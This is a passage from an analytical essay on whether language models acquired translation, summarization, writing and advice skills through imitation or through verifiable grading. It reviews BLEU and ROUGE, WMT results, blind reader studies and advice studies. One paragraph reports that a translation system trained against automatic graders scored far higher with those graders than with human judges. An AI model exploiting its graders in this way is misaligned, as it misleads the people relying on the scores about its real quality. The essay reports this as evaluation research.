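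A program first labeled the language of every token and flagged passages that contained a run of English and a run of another language. It flagged 1.4% of all passages. The researchers read 100 that mixed English and French. About 20 contained translations. Another 20 or so had related content in the two languages, such as literary criticism in one language about a book in the other. In 55, the passage cited a name or book title in its original language, recorded people switching languages in conversation, or contained unrelated text from the same web page. The program had flagged the remaining five by mistake.

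A second program then compared the meanings of sentences within each bilingual passage to find translated pairs. It found at least one pair in 0.34% of all passages and more than 30 million pairs in total, with thousands for every language and more than a million for each of the most common ones. The pairs were fairly good translations. A conventional translation system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection.

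To measure how much the pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM, with one billion and eight billion parameters, on about 105 billion tokens each. They removed the passages with translations, then all bilingual passages, and finally everything that wasn't English, replacing what they removed with other text so that the total stayed the same. The passages with translations had made up only 0.5% of the training examples. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

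| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations, which made up 0.5% of the training data, cut the smaller model's score by more than half and the larger model's by less than two points. With five examples in the prompt, removing them lowered the smaller model's score by 5.9 points and the larger model's by 3.0.

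The larger model's score of 17.3 is striking for a model trained on text filtered to English, but the filters missed some foreign text. They also couldn't detect translations shorter than a sentence, such as a French word followed by its English meaning, so every version of the model was trained on some examples of translation. The ability was also limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, where many words resemble English ones.

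Briakou and colleagues didn't remove the translations from the full-sized PaLM's training data, so their effect at that scale is unknown, though the trend between the two small models suggests it might be modest. For small models, the result supports the view that models learn tasks from demonstrations that appear in text by accident. It also makes GPT-3's translations less mysterious, because a model that has seen millions of translated sentences has had many examples to learn from, even though nobody graded its own attempts.

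The study also found that some early tests underestimated what models could do. Researchers usually labeled the expected output with the English name of the language, such as "French:". In PaLM's training data, translations often followed the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". When PaLM translated from English, using the language's own name raised its average chrF score from 31.1 to 45.0, mostly because it answered in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. The chrF measure is like BLEU but counts overlapping characters instead of words. With five examples in the prompt, the label made no difference.

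### News summaries in 2022 and 2023

Summarization improved more slowly than translation, or people took longer to notice the improvement. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared GPT-3's summaries of news articles with those of systems trained on large collections of human summaries. Readers strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though they scored lower on ROUGE. Newer automatic measures didn't reliably predict readers' preferences either.

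The researchers used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions, so their test didn't measure the effect of pretraining alone. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Tianyi Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared ten models, some with this "instruction tuning" and some without. They found that instruction tuning mattered more than model size for summarizing an article without examples in the prompt.

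Instruction tuning may have taught the models to summarize, or it may have made them use an ability they already had, as the label "Français:" did for PaLM's translations. The second explanation seems more likely for the basic skill, because GPT-2 had already produced recognizable summaries in response to "TL;DR:". That explanation is less clear for the quality readers liked, because OpenAI had chosen some of the tuning data using human ratings and had trained other summarizers directly on human preferences.

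Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues also found that the human summaries in the standard test sets were so poor that readers preferred those by the best models. When the researchers paid freelance writers to produce better ones, readers rated the writers' summaries and the best model's about equally. ROUGE scores on the old test sets had therefore measured how closely a system's summaries resembled ones that readers didn't like much.

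### How BLEU and ROUGE work

A program that computes BLEU, which dates from 2002, first counts how many of a translation's words also appear in the reference, the translation by a person. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the translation.

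The French sentence "Il a raté son train parce qu'il s'est réveillé trop tard" might have the reference translation "He missed his train because he woke up too late." One system writes "Because he overslept, he missed the train," which is a good translation. Another writes "He missed his plane because he woke up too late," which is wrong but differs from the reference by only one word.

If we ignore capitals and count each punctuation mark as a word, the wrong translation shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, along with 8 of its 10 two-word runs, 6 of its 9 three-word runs and 4 of its 8 four-word runs. Its BLEU score is 70. The good translation shares 6 of its 9 words and 2 of its 8 two-word runs, but no three-word runs, so its score is 0.

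ROUGE, from 2004, works similarly. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word runs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. In the version Radford and colleagues used, each score is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. If we treat our sentences as one-line summaries and ignore punctuation, we get:

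| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because he overslept, he missed the train." | 0 | 59 | 27 | 35 |
| "He missed his plane because he woke up too late." | 70 | 90 | 78 | 90 |

Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where matches in other sentences prevent a score of zero and some of the chance differences in wording average out. But a system that habitually rephrases will still score lower than one that stays close to the usual wording. Neither measure gives extra weight to factual errors, such as GPT-2's mistake about the cars.

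By Wei's five conditions for a verifiable task, these graders are fast and scalable and produce a continuous score, but they are very noisy.

### How well the scores matched expert judgment

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) compared ROUGE and 13 other automatic measures with expert ratings. The experts rated summaries from many systems for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Their ratings mostly had weak or moderate correlations with the automatic scores. Crowd workers who rated the same summaries also disagreed with the experts.

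Crowd workers proved to be unreliable graders of translations. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark every error in the output of leading systems while looking at the whole document. The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers'. The professionals also clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, while crowd workers had often failed to see a difference. Some automatic measures agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

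BLEURT and COMET, two measures of a new type that appeared in 2020, are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict the rating a new translation would get. They can treat "overslept" and "woke up too late" as nearly the same in meaning. In 2022, the results paper from the main annual comparison of translation metrics had "Stop using BLEU" in its title.

In *North Small Translate*, a September 2026 paper on its own translation model, the AI company Cohere (2026) reports that two widely used learned metrics no longer correlate well with human evaluation. This may be because the metrics learned from ratings of older systems, whose errors were easier to spot. Cohere used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead.

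Human judgment remains the standard for checking these graders, but it is still noisy. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks, language models agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with one another. But it also found low agreement, which varied a lot with the language, the kind of text and the rating method. So we can't count on the close agreement between raters that made translation look like one of the more checkable skills.

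### Dates of the skills and the graders

We can now compare when each skill appeared with when somebody could grade it automatically.

| Skill | Language models without training for the specific task | Standard automatic grader at the time | Better automatic graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | Crude in 2019 (GPT-2), good in 2020 (GPT-3) | BLEU, from 2002 | Learned metrics from 2020, language models as judges from about 2023 |
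| Translation out of English | Very poor in 2019, uneven in 2020 | BLEU | The same, though they can overlook output in the wrong language |
| News summarization | Crude in 2019, preferred by readers in 2022 after instruction tuning | ROUGE, from 2004 | None that reliably predicted readers' preferences in 2022 |
| Fluent prose | Coherent paragraphs in 2019 (GPT-2) | None in general use | Language models as judges from about 2023, which can disagree with readers |

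Good learned metrics for translation appeared in the same year as GPT-3, and bilingual readers could always check a sentence in seconds, so it would be misleading to say that models mastered translation long before anyone could grade it. The verifiability thesis correctly predicts this early success but explains it wrongly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't learn from anyone's checks. Summarization and prose are better evidence against the thesis because models acquired those skills before reliable automatic graders existed, although instruction tuning complicates the evidence from summarization.

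### Did crude graders guide the research?

A defender of the thesis can object that a poor grader is still useful. BLEU may not be able to rank two good translators, but it can easily separate a system that scores 5 from one that scores 39, and researchers used it for years to decide which methods to keep. For example, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, and supported it mainly with high BLEU scores on two translation tests. Han and colleagues also looked at BLEU when deciding how often their models should produce new translations. Without a quick way to score translations, progress might well have been slower.

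This objection has some force, but it concerns how researchers choose among methods. They could use BLEU to learn that one design was better than another, but that is very little information compared with the billions of tokens a model then learns from. The use of BLEU also doesn't explain the other skills. GPT-2's developers tuned the training of each model by measuring how well it predicted held-out web text, and the model that predicted best could write prose, summarize and translate a little.

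The defender might then point out that predicting the next token is itself easy to check, because the right answer is already in the text and a computer can score billions of predictions. But this is also true when the text is a love letter or career advice. If easy checking of predictions is enough, the thesis no longer gives us a reason to expect hard-to-verify skills to come late.

### Earlier systems also learned by imitation

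Another objection is that none of this was new. Well before GPT-2, developers had trained translation systems on parallel text, such as the standard French-English collection from 2014, which contains about 40 million sentence pairs. These systems minimized the same next-token loss as a language model. By 2020 the best of them were much better than GPT-3 at translating from English into other languages.

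This is correct, and it means people often give language models too much credit for translation. But these systems also learned by imitation, so they don't support the verifiability thesis. Governments, companies and publishers had produced large amounts of parallel text for their own reasons, which gave the systems plenty of examples to copy.

Translation has a weakness as a test case because the same human translations can serve as both training data and the references that BLEU requires. A skill with many demonstrations therefore tends to have an automatic grader as well, which makes it hard to tell which of the two mattered. The same is true of news summaries, but much less so of stories and advice, where an existing example gives a program little basis for judging a different one.

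### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the best-known comparison of translation systems. The organizers chose many of the 2025 texts because a program predicted they would be difficult. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators judged the leading systems on 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the annotators marked the errors in each passage, then scored it from 0 to 100. They rated human translations the same way.

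Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, and it equaled or beat the human translation in 10 of them. Human translations were available for 15 pairs and were in the top group for only 6. They were ordinary professional work, without the rounds of editing that a published book gets.

The table shows some results for translation from English. The last column is for Shy-hunyuan-MT, which came first in a preliminary automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri.

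| English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it by reinforcement learning against two automatic graders, a learned metric and a language model acting as judge. Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain why automatic graders rated it so much higher than people did. When Kocmi and the other organizers (2025) published the preliminary automatic ranking, they warned of a related bias toward systems that use such metrics to pick among several drafts.

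Egyptian Arabic is the most extreme case. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, when the task was to write as Egyptians speak. A person notices this at once, but Kocmi and colleagues note that automatic graders would probably miss it, because developers don't usually tell them which language to expect. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in its size class for 10 language pairs after training against the graders, but that training made its automatic scores a poor guide to its quality.

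Literary texts surprisingly got the highest scores of any type, even though their quality is the hardest to define. The organizers hadn't selected these texts for difficulty, and the English one was an amateur story from a fan fiction site. They also point out that annotators looking for errors may give a high score to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice. So the result is good evidence that machines can translate fiction accurately, but weaker evidence that people would enjoy reading the translations.

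The 2026 test set was harder again. An expanded version of the 2024 set covers translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, and Cohere describes it as mostly "solved" by the top systems. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports one automatic grader's rankings on the 2026 texts. Human post-editing, in which a translator corrects a draft, had the best average rank, 1.3. Human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind many machine systems. Given how the 2025 automatic ranking turned out, we would need human judgments to know whether the edited versions were that much better.

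### Languages with little written text

If models learn to translate from examples, they should be worse at languages in which people have written less. Briakou and colleagues' results for PaLM allow a fairly clean test. They divided the 44 languages into three groups by the amount of text in the training data and had the models translate the same sentences from each language into English, with five examples in each prompt. Since the English reference translations were identical, we can compare the BLEU scores between groups.

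| Languages | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Full PaLM, 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with the most text | 14.8 | 30.4 | 40.6 |
| 11 with a medium amount | 5.7 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| 29 with the least text | 0.8 | 6.6 | 35.4 |

Models of every size scored higher on languages with more training text. Pretraining uses no grader for any language, so better graders can't explain this. The gap was much smaller for the full PaLM, which had more parameters and was trained on more text in total. Perhaps a large model needs fewer examples of each language because it can apply what it learned from the others.

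It is harder to determine which kind of text matters, because languages with little text of their own also had few translations. The number of passages in a language and the number of passages with translations had a correlation of 0.94.

The 2025 WMT results fit this pattern only loosely. Machines lost to the human translators in Icelandic and Estonian, which have relatively little text, but also in Japanese, which has a lot. In Bhojpuri, which has little text on the web, Gemini beat the human translation, probably helped by Bhojpuri's close relation to Hindi and their shared script. The comparison also depends on how good the particular human translators were.

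Systems asked to translate into Maasai, an East African language, often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation also scored under 10, and the correlation between different annotators' scores for the same passages was only 0.17, so we can't use these scores to judge how far the machines are from a competent translator. Languages like Maasai lack graders as well as text, which would make it difficult to improve a model by reinforcement learning.

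A system built for such languages can do better. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes models for 1,600 languages and reports human ratings of their translations on a five-point scale. Between languages with medium or large amounts of text, the new models averaged 4.03 and the strongest existing systems 3.45. From those languages into ones with little text, the new models averaged 2.99 and the existing systems 1.61. In the opposite direction, the new models averaged 3.26, so they were still worse at writing a language with little text than at reading one, much as GPT-2 was with French. In three directions, including Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, most translations by both the new and the existing systems got the lowest score.

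## Blind comparisons by readers: prose, style and advice

No program grades stories, poems or advice even as well as BLEU grades translations, so researchers have asked readers to judge them instead. The researchers usually hide who wrote each text, then ask readers which one a person wrote or which is better. Some studies use ordinary readers and others use experts, and the two groups don't always agree.

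GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were base models, so their results reflect pretraining alone. ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had all gone through RLHF before researchers compared them with human writers. If readers like what these models write, pretraining may be much of the reason, but it can't be the only one.

### News articles, stories and recipes

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues asked readers to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, using articles of about 200 words. Since GPT-3 was a base model, the researchers put three earlier news articles in the prompt to show it what to write. Readers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right 86% of the time about articles by a deliberately bad control model. The researchers point out that factual errors can reveal that a model wrote an article, because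 it has no access to the events behind the headline. But readers who don't know about those events can't use this clue.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, ran a broader test with 780 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person read five passages of a little over 100 words, some written by people and the rest by either GPT-2 or GPT-3, which had again seen three human examples. The table shows how often readers identified the author correctly. The last column is for a separate group who practiced first.

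| Type of text | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 57% |
| Local news | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| All | 58% | 50% | 55% |

Readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's stories from stories by people. They judged 36% of GPT-3's stories to be machine-written, and about 40% of those by people. Different readers' answers hardly agreed, even though about half of the answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

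Clark and colleagues also looked at a sample of the reasons people gave. Nearly half concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter concerned content. People drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Some took a spelling mistake as a sign of a human author, while others expected machines to be bad at grammar.

The researchers then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new judges. One group got written advice about what to look for, another practiced on three passages and saw the answers explained, and the third compared three pairs of human and machine passages. Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference, and only when the researchers combined the results for all three types of text. Judges who had this training were still wrong 45% of the time. The training had a larger effect on what they paid attention to. In a sample of their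 comments, the share about content doubled to 50%.

More thorough training may work better. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) cites an earlier study in which trained judges recognized text by a smaller version of GPT-2 up to 71.4% of the time. It also cites a study in which annotators rated GPT-3's text as more human-like than text written by people, which suggests that the annotators had a poor idea of how people write.

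These tests show that pretraining alone had taught a model to write short, ordinary prose that a quick reader couldn't distinguish from a person's. They don't show that GPT-3 was a good writer, because Clark and colleagues took their human stories from Reddit without selecting for quality, and cut every passage off soon after 100 words, before a plot had much time to become incoherent.

For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), paid workers marked individual errors in GPT-3's text and in human news articles. They marked about as many in the journalists' writing as in GPT-3's at its best setting, which always picked the most likely token after applying a penalty for repetition. The researchers then checked 160 of the marks by hand and estimated that 48% of those in GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% in the human articles. Many of the other marks were false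 alarms or stray web text, such as an advertisement in the middle of an article. With the same number of marks, GPT-3 would therefore have made about five times as many real errors.

### Poems in the style of famous poets

Poetry should be a harder test than news, because a poem that avoids mistakes isn't necessarily good. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, used five poems each by ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, which had been through RLHF, to "write a short poem in the style of" each poet, and kept the first five results.

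Each participant read ten poems, some by one poet and the rest AI imitations of that poet. They correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, which is slightly but statistically significantly worse than guessing. The five poems that readers were least likely to judge human-written were all by real poets, according to a press release from Nature Asia. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who didn't know who had written the poems rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

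About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds weren't familiar at all with their assigned poet. Porter and Machery think participants preferred ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand. Participants complained more often that a poem didn't make sense when a human had written it.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, objects to the word "indistinguishable." Davis, a computer scientist, read the whole collection and found that almost all the ChatGPT poems used a few simple forms. He proposes classifying a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of both the human and the ChatGPT poems. He devised it after seeing those poems, which inflates that figure, but it also correctly classified 85%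 of the 702 poems in an anthology as human. So the readers could have told the poems apart quite easily if they had known what to look for.

Davis also argues that the poems fail as imitations. All five poems in Walt Whitman's style rhyme, though Whitman is famous for unrhymed verse. ChatGPT did get the general mood right, making the Whitman poems celebratory and the Sylvia Plath poems angry. Davis compares ChatGPT to an untalented poet who has read only a one-sentence summary of each author. Three of the poems also copied lines from the originals, and one of the three was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

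Davis knew which poems were by ChatGPT, so his judgment wasn't blind, and other critics might be kinder. But his point about form doesn't depend on taste. The experiment is good evidence that people who seldom read poetry enjoyed ChatGPT's verse, but weak evidence that ChatGPT could imitate a poet's style. Lay readers' preferences were a poor guide to literary reputation long before AI. Davis recalls that when the critic I. A. Richards gave students unsigned poems in the 1920s, several students praised bombast and sneered at D. H. Lawrence and Gerard Manley Hopkins.

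### Imitating authors by prompting and by fine-tuning

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, separated expert readers from lay readers and tested whether additional imitation improves a model's writing. The 28 human writers came from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. Each received 20 excerpts by a well-known author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a scene. They then wrote up to 450 words about the scene in that style, with no time limit. The 50 authors included Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

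The researchers tested AI in two ways:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and excerpts as the human writers.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors and divided them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original excerpt when given its description.

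The fine-tuning was purely imitation. Nobody scored the model's attempts, and the training data left out the scenes used in the test.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of human and AI excerpts, and no writer judged their own work. In some pairs, the judges chose the better-written excerpt. In others, they also saw the author's original version and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

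The researchers report most of their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the probability of choosing the AI excerpt, the ratio is (p / (1 − p))², so an odds ratio of 0.13 means readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The table gives all the results in this form.

| Chance of choosing the AI excerpt | Experts | General readers |
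|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, prompted | 27% | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

Experts strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models, but fine-tuning on the author's own prose reversed this preference. The change was largest for style, as we would expect, but the share of experts' quality judgments that favored the model also rose from 27% to 58%. This suggests that a skill can improve without anything scoring the model's attempts.

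The comparison has some flaws. Prompting was tested with three models and 50 authors, but fine-tuning only with GPT-4o and 30 authors, so training was not the only difference between the two conditions. Each fine-tuned model contributed a single excerpt. The researchers supplied the plot, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could invent a good story or sustain one for 300 pages. The fine-tuned models also outdid graduate students at imitating famous authors, which doesn't show that they write as well as those authors.

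It is also unclear what fine-tuning taught GPT-4o, which had already been through RLHF. The model may have learned each author's style from the books, or it may have learned the style in pretraining, with fine-tuning only removing some flaws introduced by the training in between. Two findings fit the second explanation. Models fine-tuned on authors with more published text did no better than the others. And before fine-tuning, clichés partly explained why experts disliked text that detection software recognized as AI, but this effect almost disappeared afterward. The software recognized 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. On either explanation, the model learned the style by imitation, whether in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

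### Expert and lay judges

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured agreement among readers with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 for experts, depending on the task, and between 0.08 and 0.26 for general readers. Judgments of literary style are therefore very noisy when they come from ordinary readers and moderately noisy when they come from trained writers. This complicates Wei's condition that a verifiable task should have little noise, because the amount of noise depends on who checks.

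General readers leaned toward the AI's writing when judging the quality of the prompted excerpts, while experts strongly preferred the humans' writing. Adding more general readers wouldn't bring their average verdict closer to the experts'. A developer who trained a reward model on the general readers' choices might therefore push a language model toward prose that experts like less.

The experts aren't necessarily right about what makes prose good. Their similar training may have given them similar tastes, and most books are for general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. People who choose to take such a quiz may not be typical, but the result is close to the 57% for general readers and prompted models.

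### Answers to patients' questions

Experts might be harder to please with advice than other readers, because they can recognize mistakes. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that verified doctors had answered on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Three members of a team of five health professionals compared each doctor's answer with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

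The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'. The relative difference in empathy was even larger, with 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers rated empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

ChatGPT's answers were also longer, averaging 211 words, about four times the doctors' 52. For example, one person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied, "Sounds like you will be fine," added a line about flushing the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, described when to get help, and said that blindness was unlikely. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's answer. A doctor volunteering on a forum has little reason to write that much, and would probably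 say more to a patient in a clinic.

Length doesn't explain the whole difference. Even against the longest quarter or so of the doctors' answers, the judges preferred ChatGPT's 62% of the time. But the judges had coauthored the study, and they didn't separately check the answers for accuracy. No patients took part, so the study couldn't show whether they would have understood the answers, followed them or recovered faster.

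Later studies of this forum have mostly found the same result as Ayers and colleagues. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample, who also rated the chatbot higher for quality and empathy. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, assessors rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers positively more than 90% of the time on nine of ten measures. They rated the doctors' replies negatively at least 45% of the time, also on nine of the ten measures.

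More specialized questions have produced different results. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), doctors outperformed ChatGPT at answering real questions about medication, even though their answers were again less than half as long. But the evaluators recognized ChatGPT's answers in 209 of 210 cases, so the comparison was not effectively blind, and their opinion of AI may have influenced the ratings. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026) describes an earlier study of questions about sleep in which laypeople found ChatGPT more helpful than sleep specialists. Professionals agreed that ChatGPT was more empathetic, but found the specialists' answers more helpful.

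### Advice on personal problems

Newspaper advice columnists write sympathetic advice for a living, whereas the forum doctors weren't trying very hard to be sympathetic. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten columns, including Dear Abby and The Ethicist, and had ChatGPT answer them using GPT-4, which had also been through RLHF. Each of 404 people on Mechanical Turk read one question with both answers. They tended to find ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete, empathetic, helpful and better overall.

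ChatGPT's answers were again longer, so the researchers ran a second survey of 401 people with its answers limited to about the length of the columnist's, and the preference remained. Participants couldn't tell which answer came from a computer: 54% guessed correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second. Even so, 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would rather have a human answer their own questions.

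The study doesn't show whether the advice was right. ChatGPT only had to answer the question, while a columnist also has to entertain readers who don't have the problem, which may call for wit or bluntness that a person seeking help wouldn't want.

Professionals have judged such advice favorably too. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians compared GPT-4's answers with those of experts in a Swedish newspaper column. They couldn't tell the two apart, and they rated GPT-4's advice at least as highly for scientific quality and empathy. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked models' answers above the top-voted advice on Reddit for effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to its successor GPT-5 on almost every measure.

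One exception is *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (2025), which studied messages to people trying to lose weight. Participants found the human messages slightly more helpful, even after the researchers improved the AI ones. But participants mistook half of the AI messages for human ones.

All of these models had been through RLHF, which matters more for advice than for news articles. In most of these studies, people choose between two answers or rate them, much as they do in RLHF. The models had in effect been trained for this kind of test, so their high scores aren't evidence that imitation alone is enough.

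Early results for less heavily trained models were much worse. Clark and colleagues recommended testing whether text is useful, and gave the example of TuringAdvice (Zellers and colleagues, 2021), a test in which readers compare a model's advice with a person's. The original GPT-3 gave advice at least as helpful as the person's in 4% of cases. A smaller model fine-tuned on a large collection of advice from Reddit reached 14%. GPT-3 might have done better with a different prompt, but pretraining alone seems to have produced convincing news articles well before it produced advice that people found as helpful as a human's.

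### Where the judgments disagree

A text may pass for human, please readers or impress experts without doing all three. The table compares results for models trained with RLHF.

| Task | Could judges identify the AI text? | Lay readers preferred | Experts preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems in a poet's style | No | AI | Humans, according to Davis |
| Author imitation, prompted | Not asked, but software could | AI for quality, neither for style | Humans |
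| Author imitation, fine-tuned | Not asked, and software mostly couldn't | AI | AI, though only narrowly for quality |
| Medical questions on Reddit | Not asked | AI | AI |
| Newspaper advice | No | AI | AI or neither |
| Questions about medication | Almost always | Not asked | Doctors |

In the comparisons that included lay readers, they preferred the AI or had no preference, except in the weight-loss study, where participants found the human messages slightly more helpful. Experts were harder to please than lay readers in literature and specialized medicine, but not in everyday advice. This may be because poets and pharmacologists know to look for specific faults that other people miss, while experts in everyday problems have fewer such faults to look for. It may also be because doctors on forums and columnists are easier to outperform than a poet like Whitman.

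Readers who fail to identify AI text may like it, dislike it or hardly care. Porter and Machery's readers expected to prefer human poems, so they took the clear, pleasant ones to be human. Because their guesses about authorship reflected which poems they liked, the results on detection and preference are not independent evidence.

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text also affect their ratings. In the second poetry experiment, people who thought the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities, whether or not AI had written them. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found that answers seemed most empathetic when a chatbot had written them but the researchers attributed them to a doctor. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) reports that people rated ChatGPT's advice above human advice only when they didn't know where it came from. The Swedish clinicians also gave higher ratings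 to whatever they believed an expert had written. Hiding the author removes this bias but makes the comparison less realistic, because most people who ask a chatbot for advice know that it is a chatbot.

### Liking advice and benefiting from it

Suppose someone asks a model whether to lend $5,000 to a brother who has trouble with money. The model suggests lending only what the person can afford to lose and putting the terms in writing. A reader can decide within a minute whether this advice is thoughtful and clear. But it might take years to find out how the advice affects the person's life, because that depends on whether the brother repays the loan and whether asking him to sign something starts a quarrel.

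In all the studies of advice so far, the judges read the advice but never saw what happened to anyone who took it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, followed people afterward in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked all the participants what they had done and how they were.

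About 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 60% of the control group, whose conversations also contained some suggestions. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60% followed advice that the researchers classed as high-stakes.

The advice seemed acceptable by professional standards. Clinicians, career coaches and family counselors helped the researchers train a filter to catch harmful replies before participants saw them. The researchers read the replies it flagged and judged that only 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages might have done harm.

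But people who got advice ended up no better off than those who chatted about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about problems is unpleasant. By the follow-up, the estimated difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. The difference was just as large for advice about hobbies.

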